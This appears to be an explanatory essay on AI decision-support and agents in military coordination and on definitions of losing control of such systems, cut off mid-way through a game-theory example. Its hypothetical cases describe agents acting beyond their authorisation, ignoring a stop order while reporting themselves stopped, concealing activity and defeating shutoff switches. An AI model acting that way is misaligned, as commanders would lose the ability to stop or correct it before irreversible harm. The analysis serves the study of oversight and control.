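# AI in Military Coordination and the Risk of Losing Control in a Crisis

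## Military coordination and the parts of it AI now does

Military coordination means deciding which forces do what, where and when, and keeping their actions consistent as the situation changes. A headquarters coordinates when it sends a tanker aircraft to meet fighters that need fuel, when it holds artillery fire because friendly infantry are crossing the valley, and when it picks which six of forty reported targets to strike with its six missiles. Officers and their staffs used to do all of this. AI systems now do a growing share. They merge intelligence reports, draft plans, propose which unit should strike which target and, increasingly, run several such steps in a row.

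People who study the risks of using AI in military coordination worry about loss of control, meaning that the officers and politicians responsible for an operation might be unable to stop or contain it in time. They worry most about crises, because a leader who fears a first strike, or has only minutes to respond to one, has a reason to let the AI act. Judging this risk requires knowing how armed forces coordinate and which steps they have already handed to software.

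### How commanders direct a force

Soldiers call the directing of forces command and control. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines it as the exercise of "authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over that commander's forces. Command means deciding who has authority and what the force is to achieve. Control follows, as the commander checks progress and makes corrections when reports come back that, for example, a bridge is down or a battalion is late.

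Commanders can't foresee everything that will happen after they give an order, so they also state their intent, a short account of the operation's purpose and the situation it should produce. Suppose a general orders a battalion to destroy a bridge by noon. If the enemy lays a floating bridge a mile upstream at eleven, the battalion could carry out the order and the enemy could still cross. If the general had also said that the purpose was to keep enemy reserves east of the river until Thursday, the battalion's commander would know to deal with the second bridge too.

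Prussian reformers built a style of command on this idea after Napoleon beat their army at Jena, and the German army wrote it into its drill regulations in 1888 under the name *Auftragstaktik*. The superior set a goal, the resources and a time limit. The subordinate chose the method, and could even break an earlier directive if the situation in front of him called for it. In the U.S. Army's version, called mission command, subordinates must know their profession, and they and the commander must trust each other and share an understanding of the situation.

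A military staff turns the commander's intent into orders that units can carry out. In a large American headquarters, numbered sections divide the work. The J2 handles intelligence, the J3 current operations, and the J5 plans. The staff collects reports, develops several possible courses of action, tests each against a likely enemy response, and presents the comparison to the commander. After the commander chooses, the staff writes the order, which specifies each unit's task, timing, boundaries, and supplies.

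Military planning takes time. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, complain that the American process has barely changed since Napoleon's day and that plans take two years to write. They write for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon, so they have an interest in making this complaint. But the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, has made a similar but milder complaint, calling joint planning "complex, time-consuming, and resource-intensive" in a solicitation quoted in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025).

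Officers often describe military coordination as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the "OODA loop" of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Observing means taking in reports. Orienting means working out from them what something is, whose it is and what it is about to do. Then someone decides, someone acts, and the results come back as new observations. Boyd cared about relative speed because a force that completes the loop faster than its opponent leaves the opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. The same idea appears throughout the Army's manual, and it explains much of AI's appeal to soldiers, since orienting consists largely of reading, comparing and drafting.

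### One order, from sensor to unit

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a road at dusk, and the footage includes a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher. A report of the truck passes through several steps before any aircraft or artillery battery is assigned to attack it, and software can play a different part at each step.

| Step | What has to happen | What a system can do |
|---|---|---|
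| Detection | Someone notices the truck in the footage | Inform: mark the object and label it |
| Identification | Analysts compare it with radar, intercepted signals and older images | Inform: merge the reports and attach a confidence score |
| Prioritisation | The staff ranks it against every other target | Recommend: propose a ranking |
| Pairing | The staff picks an aircraft or battery, and a munition | Recommend: propose the match |
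| Approval | An officer checks the law, the rules of engagement and the civilians nearby, then says yes or no | Inform or recommend; decide, if a commander has delegated that authority |
| Tasking | The order reaches the unit, and the staff adjusts fuel, airspace and neighbouring units | Execute: send the order, rebook the tanker, close the airspace |
| Assessment | Someone finds out what the strike hit | Inform: compare images from before and after |

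Formally, a human decides at the approval step, but software may have already decided much by then. If the detection model misses a truck, no commander considers it. An officer may also review a school bus as a launcher because the model labeled it as one. Delegation means giving a system authority to decide what a person would otherwise decide, and it can happen at steps that nobody in the headquarters thinks of as decisions.

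Tasking brings a different problem, because coordination makes units depend on one another. Once software has moved the tanker, some other mission is short of fuel. An officer who then wants to call off the strike on the truck also has to undo several other changes, if there is still time.

### Decision-support systems, agents and weapons

Arguments about military AI often conflate decision-support systems with autonomous weapons. A decision-support system informs or recommends, while a human formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it updated in January 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a senior-level review before development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's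 Maven AI as a core military system*.

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and memory that carries out a task over many steps without approval for each one. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* describes an agent as a model, which is a set of learned numbers, wrapped in tools, memory and planning loops. The Cipher Brief column *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* says a military agent should be able to work out the commander's intent, derive the subordinate tasks from it and carry them out across several platforms unprompted. It contrasts a system that warns of a storm with one that moves the fleet into harbour before the rain starts.

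An agent that only searches databases and writes up options is providing decision support. An agent may also carry out actions, and the difficult cases are those in which it never fires a weapon, because rules written for weapons do not clearly cover it. Software that moves surveillance drones from one border to another, or turns a supply convoy around, can still commit a force to a course of action.

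Most AI agents in the Pentagon do routine administrative work on unclassified networks. Williams, in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*, reports that staff have built more than 100,000 of them with low-code tools and that they run about 25,000 sessions a day, but these numbers don't measure how much command has been delegated. Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks other networks, comes closer to delegating command. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, is building a workforce of agents for all three jobs, an effort that began in April 2026 with a handful of roles such as data engineer.

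### Who approves, and when

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, while with a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person intervenes. If the officer responsible for the truck has fallen asleep, the order never goes out when she is in the loop, but the battery fires when she is on the loop.

In October 2026, Eubank said that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop," MeriTalk reported. He also said that his headquarters decides daily and weekly which tasks the agents may do alone, and gives them more autonomy as they prove reliable.

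Tadross and Jonker want commanders to move from being "in" the loop to being "on" it. They argue that a human who reviews every data packet creates a "fatal bottleneck", and that commanders should instead set strategic intent and direct the machine's logic. They have a point that reviewing packets is a poor use of a general's attention. But the choice between the two roles matters most at approval and tasking, and they don't say whether a strike order could go out without a human agreeing to it.

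Pre-delegation is authority that a commander gives in advance, for use if stated conditions arise or contact is lost. For example, the order might be to fire if the link fails and the launcher raises its missile. Armies have long done something similar with people. The U.S. Army's manual quotes the Army's Field Service Regulation of 1905, which advised against detailed instructions where orders travel slowly or the sender cannot foresee the circumstances. It said the order should stress the objective and leave the means open. This works because a good subordinate notices when the sender's assumptions no longer hold.

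People disagree about whether an agent can fill the subordinate's place. The War on the Rocks essayist, who runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby, thinks it can, provided that commanders first watch how agents perform when cut off. He concedes that an agent can't be held accountable as a person can, so the commander must accept all the risk. He also reports that agents' abilities are uneven. In tests by the nonprofit METR, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. Commanders therefore can't safely assume that an agent that does hard tasks can also do easy ones, as they usually can with a lieutenant.

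### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented American system is the Maven Smart System, a full command-and-control platform that grew out of a much narrower project. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone footage, because analysts had more video than they could watch. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built the full platform.

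Tom's Hardware describes public demonstrations in which Palantir's platform takes in more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, also lists troop records, logistics and the state of supplies. On the screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. An "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" then proposes which weapons platform and munition to assign to each target. In the case of the truck, Maven could contribute to every step from detecting it to pairing it with a weapon.

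Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. That figure doesn't measure how many of the recommendations are right. Tom's Hardware also relays a report that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The larger cell surely made mistakes too, but it had far more people who might have caught them.

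Whitworth also announced that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no human involvement in preparing or disseminating it. This intelligence would only inform commanders' decisions, but a commander who approves a strike based on it may be the first person to examine the evidence.

James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps told units at every echelon to give accounts to authorised personnel from 1 October.

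Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that Maven was also moving into force disposition, modelling and simulation, and that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (ExecutiveGov, 2026). During the Iran war, technical experts at Transportation Command, which moves American forces and supplies, prototyped dozens of apps alongside its operators, some of them AI bots (Vincent, 2026). Logistics gets less attention than targeting, but it determines which operations are possible.

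### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel opened their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces called it Operation Epic Fury. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Stanley credits the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly estimated the pace after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day.

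Maven's role in this is harder to establish. According to Verkkouutiset's *USA käytti Iranissa uutta sotatekoälyä*, a Finnish report on a Washington Post story, people familiar with Maven told the Post that the system, with Anthropic's Claude model embedded in it, supplied precise locations, ranked the targets automatically and turned weeks of planning into real-time work. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its wartime performance. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) infers a central role from the pace of the strikes, but the pace alone is weak evidence, since a high strike rate also requires aircraft, munitions and target lists that planners may have drawn up long before.

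On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. Media reports cite US officials confirming American involvement and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outdated intelligence would have entered at the identification stage, while an ignored warning suggests a failure closer to approval. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry, so outsiders cannot say what part Maven played.

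Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the AI's answer afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice can speed up the same error. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment argued more broadly that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

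The war also showed how hard it is to remove a model once it is in use. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and President Trump ordered the government to phase out the company's tools within six months. The Post reported that commanders depended on the system and that the Pentagon would keep using it until it had a replacement. Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware thought removing Claude from classified networks could take up to 18 months.

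### Agent Network and Thunderforge

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, announced Agent Network, a project under its January AI strategy. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply technology, and the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. The speed is the department's own claim, and it doesn't include the time needed to judge the options.

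The Department of War states that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Elsewhere it gives the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes the humans as having "supervisory roles". Supervisors may be only "on the loop", monitoring the system and able to intervene, rather than "in the loop", making every decision. The public descriptions do not make clear which role humans have in steps short of a strike.

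Thunderforge is meant for an earlier stage, planning. The Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025 and named the Indo-Pacific and European commands as the first users. The system includes Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models. The military wanted a tool that could summarise large volumes of information, draft operations plans and orders, and automatically wargame courses of action. According to DefenseScoop, Thunderforge's intended uses include developing campaigns and allocating resources across a whole theatre.

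*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising Breaking Defense, says that planning teams using AI finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster in independent tests, with output at least as good as that of control groups. It does not name the organisation that ran the tests. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* uses the same figure to advertise an eBook, so the figure is best treated as a vendor's claim for now. Mission analysis is also only an early stage of planning, in which the staff works out what its task requires.

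Tadross and Jonker foresee agents that run thousands of simulations overnight and "living plans" that are revised automatically as the battlefield changes. A staff could test far more ideas than it can by hand. But if related models write the plan and simulate the enemy, they may miss the same problems. Automatic revisions may also move the plan away from the one the commander approved, unless someone decides which changes need the commander's approval.

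### NATO, China and Russia

NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out the requirement, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a notice from its communications agency, NCIA. The stated uses are intelligence fusion, targeting, battlespace awareness, planning and faster decisions. The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared for real missions on classified networks as well as exercises, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). It supports models from the French company Mistral AI and from Meta. NATO's Vice Admiral Morley was guarded about the system, telling Janes, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

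Tom's Hardware reports on a February 2026 study for which researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed thousands of procurement requests from the Chinese military. They found requests for AI to support decisions, counter US naval forces and manipulate information. These requests show what the military wants to buy, but they are poor evidence of what it has in service or who must approve the software's proposals.

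According to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis cited by Tom's Hardware, Russian forces were striking about 300 targets a day in Ukraine with unmanned systems and feeding the data they collected into AI platforms. The United States had used Maven to supply target coordinates to Ukrainian forces as early as 2022.

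## What losing control of a military AI system means

A commander can keep formal control of a military operation without having effective control of it. Formal control is the right to direct the operation, while effective control is a person's ability to understand, change and stop it.

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an op-ed about defence systems, illustrates the gap between apparent and actual control with a hypothetical logistics system. An operator discovers that some data are unreliable and suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges her order and shows the system as stopped, but a sub-agent handling part of the job keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

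Whether she has lost control depends on the definition, and people have written definitions with very different dangers in mind.

### Three definitions

The op-ed proposes an operational definition. Accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's consequential actions outside its authorised scope, within the time the mission requires. If evidence shows that they can't, control has failed for that operation. This is one writer's proposal and not an official standard, but it has the advantage of including a clock. People must detect the problem, decide what to do, deliver the instruction and confirm that it worked, so the condition for control is roughly:

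*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(deliver) + *t*(confirm) ≤ *T*

Here *T* is the time left before unacceptable harm. Suppose a convoy will reach a mined road in 20 minutes. The staff needs 12 minutes to notice the danger, 5 to decide, 2 to send a new order and 3 to hear back, a total of 22 minutes. The order arrives after 19 minutes, so the trucks might still stop. But if it doesn't get through, the staff won't find out until two minutes after the convoy reaches the road, too late to send another. Average delays can mislead, because a stop order that usually takes a second but occasionally takes an hour will sometimes arrive too late to prevent harm.

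The operational definition covers brief and local failures. If the records are missing or unreliable, it classes control as "unverified". In that case, the op-ed recommends reducing the system's permissions until the organisation can show that it can enforce them. The definition excludes anything the system does within its authorised scope, so a headquarters could reduce its recorded losses of control by authorising its software to do more.

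*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which will happen anyway, or a win in a fair lottery, which nobody can achieve reliably.

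On their account, control requires four things. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working control loop for repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in the environment, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A missile defence that can shoot down any one missile but not a thousand at once lacks this capacity. Finally, the goals of subordinates and subsystems must fit higher-level goals.

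They also express this as a function. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" when system *s* gives a high chance of achieving a plausible goal *g*. A person is in control of *g* if she has a system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". Control is therefore relative to a person and a goal. A battalion commander can lose control of his convoy while the general above him keeps control of the campaign. It also follows that a person can delegate without losing control, as a shepherd with a good dog can move the flock without directing each sheep.

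This account covers cases that the others miss, including those in which humans lose control and no AI gains it. For example, software could flood a headquarters with more reports than its staff can read. But the account sets no threshold of seriousness. Chin and colleagues say that some control is lost whenever any of the four requirements fails, which would include a late truck as well as a war that escalates out of control. The account would therefore be of little help to an officer deciding whether to raise the alarm.

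The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers, sets a very high threshold for loss of control. Under its definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes, at least one general-purpose AI system must be running "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be impossible or "extremely costly". "General-purpose" excludes a boat's autopilot or a program that only recognises tanks. "Anyone's" excludes a system that an enemy has captured, since the enemy then controls it. The condition about cost excludes an agent that engineers shut down within the hour.

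*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts this definition to confine emergency planning to catastrophic and existential risks, which is sensible for that purpose. The definition suits a military crisis less well, because a system could be out of control for ten minutes, start a battle and then shut down normally.

American legislators have proposed a broader definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quote a Senate bill that counts a system as out of control if it "operates beyond the scope intended", among other conditions. Under that wording, an operator has lost control of an agent that makes one forbidden click, even if the operator then stops it. Stix and colleagues worry that unclear definitions will lead people to raise false alarms, and then to dismiss the whole danger as speculative.

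### Four levels of failure

The op-ed separates four levels of failure: a wrong recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention and a system that no one can bring back under control. Suppose an AI agent that helps schedule tanker aircraft recommends sending the only tanker north when the fighters that need fuel are in the south. A planner can reject this wrong recommendation. If the agent is only allowed to make suggestions but rebooks the tanker itself, it has taken an unauthorised action, which the planner may still be able to reverse. The intervention fails if the planner orders the reversal and the tanker flies north anyway. At the last level, copies of the agent keep issuing orders from machines that nobody can find or shut off.

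Loss of control begins when intervention fails, or would fail if anyone tried it. Control is an ability, so people can lose it without noticing. If the planner could not have learned about the rebooking until the fighters were short of fuel, she had already lost control of the tanker, even though the agent never ignored an order from her.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a five-level severity scale with a similar dividing point. The institute's *Q&A* explains that at level 3, people can still intervene and correct course. At level 4, that ability may start to break down, and the system may be concealing what it does. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

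Irreversible harm is different from irreversible loss of control. If the fighters crash for lack of fuel, nobody can undo the crash, but the staff may regain control of the agent a minute later. Because so many military actions are irreversible, even a short loss of control can do permanent damage.

The levels also don't rank how much damage a failure does. An officer who approves a wrong recommendation can kill far more people than an agent that moves a truck without permission. To separate these questions, Stix and colleagues place 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity and persistence. They call mild and easily contained events "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They use economic cost as a stand-in for both axes, which works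 badly for a crisis because moving a missile battery to the wrong side of a river might cost almost nothing until the adversary reacts.

No one has shown that present systems could reach the last level. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes evidence of component capabilities, not of a demonstrated ability to cause full loss of control. In the 2026 agent incidents that the op-ed discusses, systems exceeded their authority and people then contained them.

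### Losing control gradually

An investigator could determine when each of those failures happened, but humans can also lose control without any event that would appear in a log.

Suppose a headquarters lets an agent draft its airlift schedule. After some months, the agent is allowed to send routine changes by itself. The staff who used to build the schedule by hand move to other work, and neighbouring headquarters connect their own software to the agent's output. A commander approves each step, and each step saves effort. Two years later, the commander still has the authority to switch the agent off, but doing so would stop the airlift because none of the remaining staff can do the agent's work. She is therefore unlikely to switch it off in a crisis.

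The *Singapore Consensus* says that humans can passively cede control, as well as lose it to systems that actively undermine them. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually. The operational definition does not cover passively ceded control, because the agent never leaves its authorised scope.

The evidence for gradual loss comes mostly from civilian life. Chin and colleagues cite research in which endoscopists became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, after using AI continuously. They also describe the payments company Klarna, which cut staff and credited its chatbots, then admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. A military headquarters would not have time to do the same if it discovered such a mistake in the first hour of a war. By one estimate, removing Claude from the Pentagon's classified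 networks could take up to 18 months, which suggests that armed forces can become dependent too, although dependence on a supplier's model is not the same as losing control of an operation.

Dependence on a system threatens people's control when the system also makes their decisions. Armies depend on radios without losing control to them, because a radio doesn't choose where the aircraft go. The op-ed's advice that operators should practise essential work without the AI would also test how much control they have, since a headquarters that can't manage without its agent for a day has control over it that is mostly formal.

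### Malfunction, misuse, hacking and regret

Militaries use the term "loss of control" loosely. Stix and colleagues found that American defence documents apply it to an enemy taking over a weapon, stolen information, mishaps in air combat and interference with command and control. Several of these are causes of losing control, and some may happen without any loss of control.

A malfunction can cause a loss of control, but does not always do so. If a drone's camera fails and the operator still lands it safely, the operator has kept control. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and made their readings unreliable. Chin and colleagues use the crash as an example of how a temporary sensor failure can end in complete loss of control of an aircraft.

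Deliberate misuse of a military AI system is almost the opposite of losing control of it. If an officer tells a targeting system to attack a village and it does, he is in control of the system, though his superiors may have lost control of him. To them the attack may look like a malfunction, but they need to arrest the officer, and repairing the software won't help.

An intruder might deceive a system's operators by feeding it false positions, while leaving them able to shut it down. If the intruder locks them out, they have lost control by the operational standard, but not by that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the intruder still controls the system. This distinction matters in a crisis because an adversary who controls the system can be threatened or bargained with and could call it off, which is not possible with a runaway agent.

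A commander who regrets an order that was obeyed did not lose control if she could have cancelled it. Suppose a general orders a strike, has a working line to the aircraft until the last minute, and wishes the next morning that she had used it to call off the strike. Her judgement failed, but she had control. If the line was dead, it is harder to say whether she had control.

### Three hard cases

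*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes questions from hazard analysis that help locate the failure in the case of the logistics stop order. Someone may give a bad order despite having good information, or because the information was false or late. A good order may never be carried out, or may reach the process without having the expected effect. In the logistics case, the operator's order was right but never reached the sub-agent. The false confirmation then gave her bad information, so she had no reason to try again.

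Those two failures need separate fixes. An order to stop must reach every process that holds delegated authority, and the operator needs a record of shipment activity that doesn't come from the AI system. Until both are fixed, she has clearly lost control of this one operation, even if the army's wider supply effort continues without trouble.

On 23 June 2025, during a US Navy test at Channel Islands Harbor in California, a support boat was towing an unmanned craft out of the harbour when the craft accelerated past the boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the boat's captain from the water, and the captain declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy as saying that, according to a preliminary investigation, the craft "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

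The Navy didn't answer DefenseScoop's question about whether the command came from a human or from a technical malfunction. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* states that a human participant sent it, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* mentions software failures among the reported causes. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, April 2026) describes a "rogue drone" that escaped human control for three minutes. According to the Navy's statement, the boat carried out an unintended command. The statement doesn't support the word "rogue" or the three-minute duration.

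The people on the water lost control of the boat for a while, but these accounts don't show that AI software made a choice or that anyone sent a stop order that failed. The accident is a poor example of AI escaping its operators. A collision at another Navy test weeks later has more to do with coordination. Reuters reported that one unmanned boat stalled and, while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another struck it and vaulted over its deck.

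**The pre-delegated strike.** Suppose a commander authorises a battery on Monday to fire if its link to her fails and a certain enemy launcher raises its missile. On Tuesday night the two governments agree a ceasefire. The commander sends a cancellation, but jamming has already cut the link. On Wednesday the launcher's crew raises the missile to unload it, and the battery fires.

The software did what she had told it to do, so there was no failure under the operational definition. An existing political commitment may not apply either. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed a US-led declaration in which, according to the op-ed, they promised to be able to deactivate military AI systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior", but the battery behaved exactly as the commander intended on Monday.

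Chin and colleagues' framework handles this case better because it treats the inability to change a goal as a way of losing control. The battery achieved its goal, but the government had adopted a new one and couldn't pass it down.

| Case | Operational definition | Chin and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics agent continues after a stop order | Control failed | Control loop failed at intervention, then at sensing | Not covered, unless regaining control is extremely costly | Failed intervention |
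| Navy boat capsizes its tug | Unverified | Brief loss of control over the tow | Not covered | Accident after a mistaken command |
| Pre-delegated strike after a ceasefire | No failure, because the strike was in scope | Government unable to change a goal | Not covered | Failed intervention, although the system obeyed |

The strike is a good reason to drop authorised scope from the definition. Loss of control is better understood as the state in which accountable humans can no longer prevent, stop or contain a system's consequential actions in the time available, whether or not someone authorised those actions earlier.

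Under this wider definition, even a gunner in a sense loses control when he fires, because nobody can recall an artillery shell. But he loses it only for the seconds or minutes of the shell's flight, when the reasons for firing rarely change. The battery's order stood for two days, and in that time the war ended. Pre-delegation becomes more dangerous the longer an order cannot be recalled and the faster the situation changes.

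### Whether the machine's intent matters

None of the three cases requires the machine to want something, as it usually does in popular accounts of AI escaping control. According to the op-ed, one can conclude that control has failed without proving that the machine meant to defy anyone. This seems right, because the operator whose shipments are going astray has the same few minutes to act whether the sub-agent is scheming or never received the message. If she had to establish its motives first, she would probably run out of time.

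The time limit and the four levels already separate a software error that an operator can correct from one that she can't. This addresses a reasonable argument for including intent, which is that without it, "loss of control" could come to mean any accident involving a computer, and people would stop paying attention to the rarer and worse danger of a system that resists them. Stix and colleagues also argue that solving misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not want, would still leave ordinary malfunctions that could set off a catastrophe.

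Intent matters much more when people are deciding what to do next. Intent needn't involve consciousness. Chin and colleagues would treat an AI as having goals if it behaves as though it does, and an agent that keeps looking for ways around an obstacle behaves this way even when it is only pursuing its assigned task. The op-ed calls this excessive persistence and says it deserves as much attention as open hostility.

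A persistent agent undermines the usual reasoning about backups, which assumes that they fail independently. Suppose a system has two shutoff switches, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But an agent that treats a shutdown as one more obstacle may defeat both switches for the same reason, so the second could add very little protection. Testing the switches only against broken equipment would not reveal this.

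## Why rivalry and crisis push commanders to delegate

People who expect armed forces to delegate more than is safe don't have to assume that commanders are reckless. Their argument has five premises:

1. The side that coordinates faster usually wins.
2. Rivals will use AI to coordinate faster.
3. Human review takes time, so a side that keeps it will be slower than a side that drops it.
4. In a crisis, leaders fear the cost of delay more than the cost of losing control.
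5. A headquarters that has handed authority to a system struggles to take it back, because its staff shrinks and it retires the older systems.

If all five premises are true, careful commanders on both sides will delegate under pressure and continue after it ends. Some of the premises have much better evidence than others.

### Evidence for and against the premises

Faster coordination has helped to win battles. Ukraine used Palantir's software to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, and *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) credits this with enabling precise long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. It is less clear that speed wins wars. The rapid American strikes on Iran, for example, didn't end the war there. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review,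 warns of "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when users think it works better than it does. A headquarters might then accept a risk in return for an advantage that doesn't exist.

Rival states are buying military AI. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and a forecast that it will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. In 2020, China made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, an official part of its military modernisation. Smaller states that can't afford to build their own models can now license them.

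A rival that buys AI may not give it authority, though, and may use it only to sort reports. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Because they are writing about AI far more capable than people, their judgment is only weak evidence about how China's army uses AI in its headquarters.

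The delay from human review matters most when the action itself takes seconds or minutes, as when a battery has to fire at an incoming missile. If aircraft need two hours to reach a target, an officer can spend 15 minutes checking the evidence while they fly without slowing the operation, as long as she can still recall them. Hurrying reviewers also makes them less useful. The Texas National Security Review article uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between rapid, intuitive judgement and slower deliberation to argue that speed pushes decision-makers towards intuition. A commander who sees officers approving everything in five seconds may reasonably question whether they are needed.

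The fear of delay is easiest to document in nuclear planning. A government might fear losing a conventional war so quickly that it would have no time to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. The same article argues that this fear could encourage pre-delegation and launch on warning (firing when sensors report an attack, before anything has landed).

Leaders have acted on similar fears before. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear launch authority in various circumstances. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a bunker. Historians disagree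 about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it, but in this account a person still made the final decision.

Leaders have some reason to fear losing the link to their forces. Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command chose to do so. These cases show that governments will sometimes accept less control to avoid being unable to respond. However, they all concern the destruction of a country's leadership or arsenal, and a general with delayed convoys has much less to fear from waiting.

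The evidence that authority is hard to take back comes mostly from staffing and procurement. If 20 people with the Maven Smart System can match the targeting output of 2,000, as has been reported, the other 1,980 won't be available to resume the work. The Pentagon's AI strategy and its attempt to remove Anthropic's Claude model also provide evidence, though some of it suggests that authority can be taken back.

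### A two-player game

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how two sensible states could both end up worse off. Nobody has measured the real numbers.

Each state either delegates its military coordination to AI or keeps human review. A state that delegates alone gains 10, and its rival loses 10. If both delegate, the advantages cancel. Each delegation also carries a chance *p* of an accident, such as an unintended strike, in which each state would lose 200. The expected loss to each state from one delegation is therefore 200*p*.

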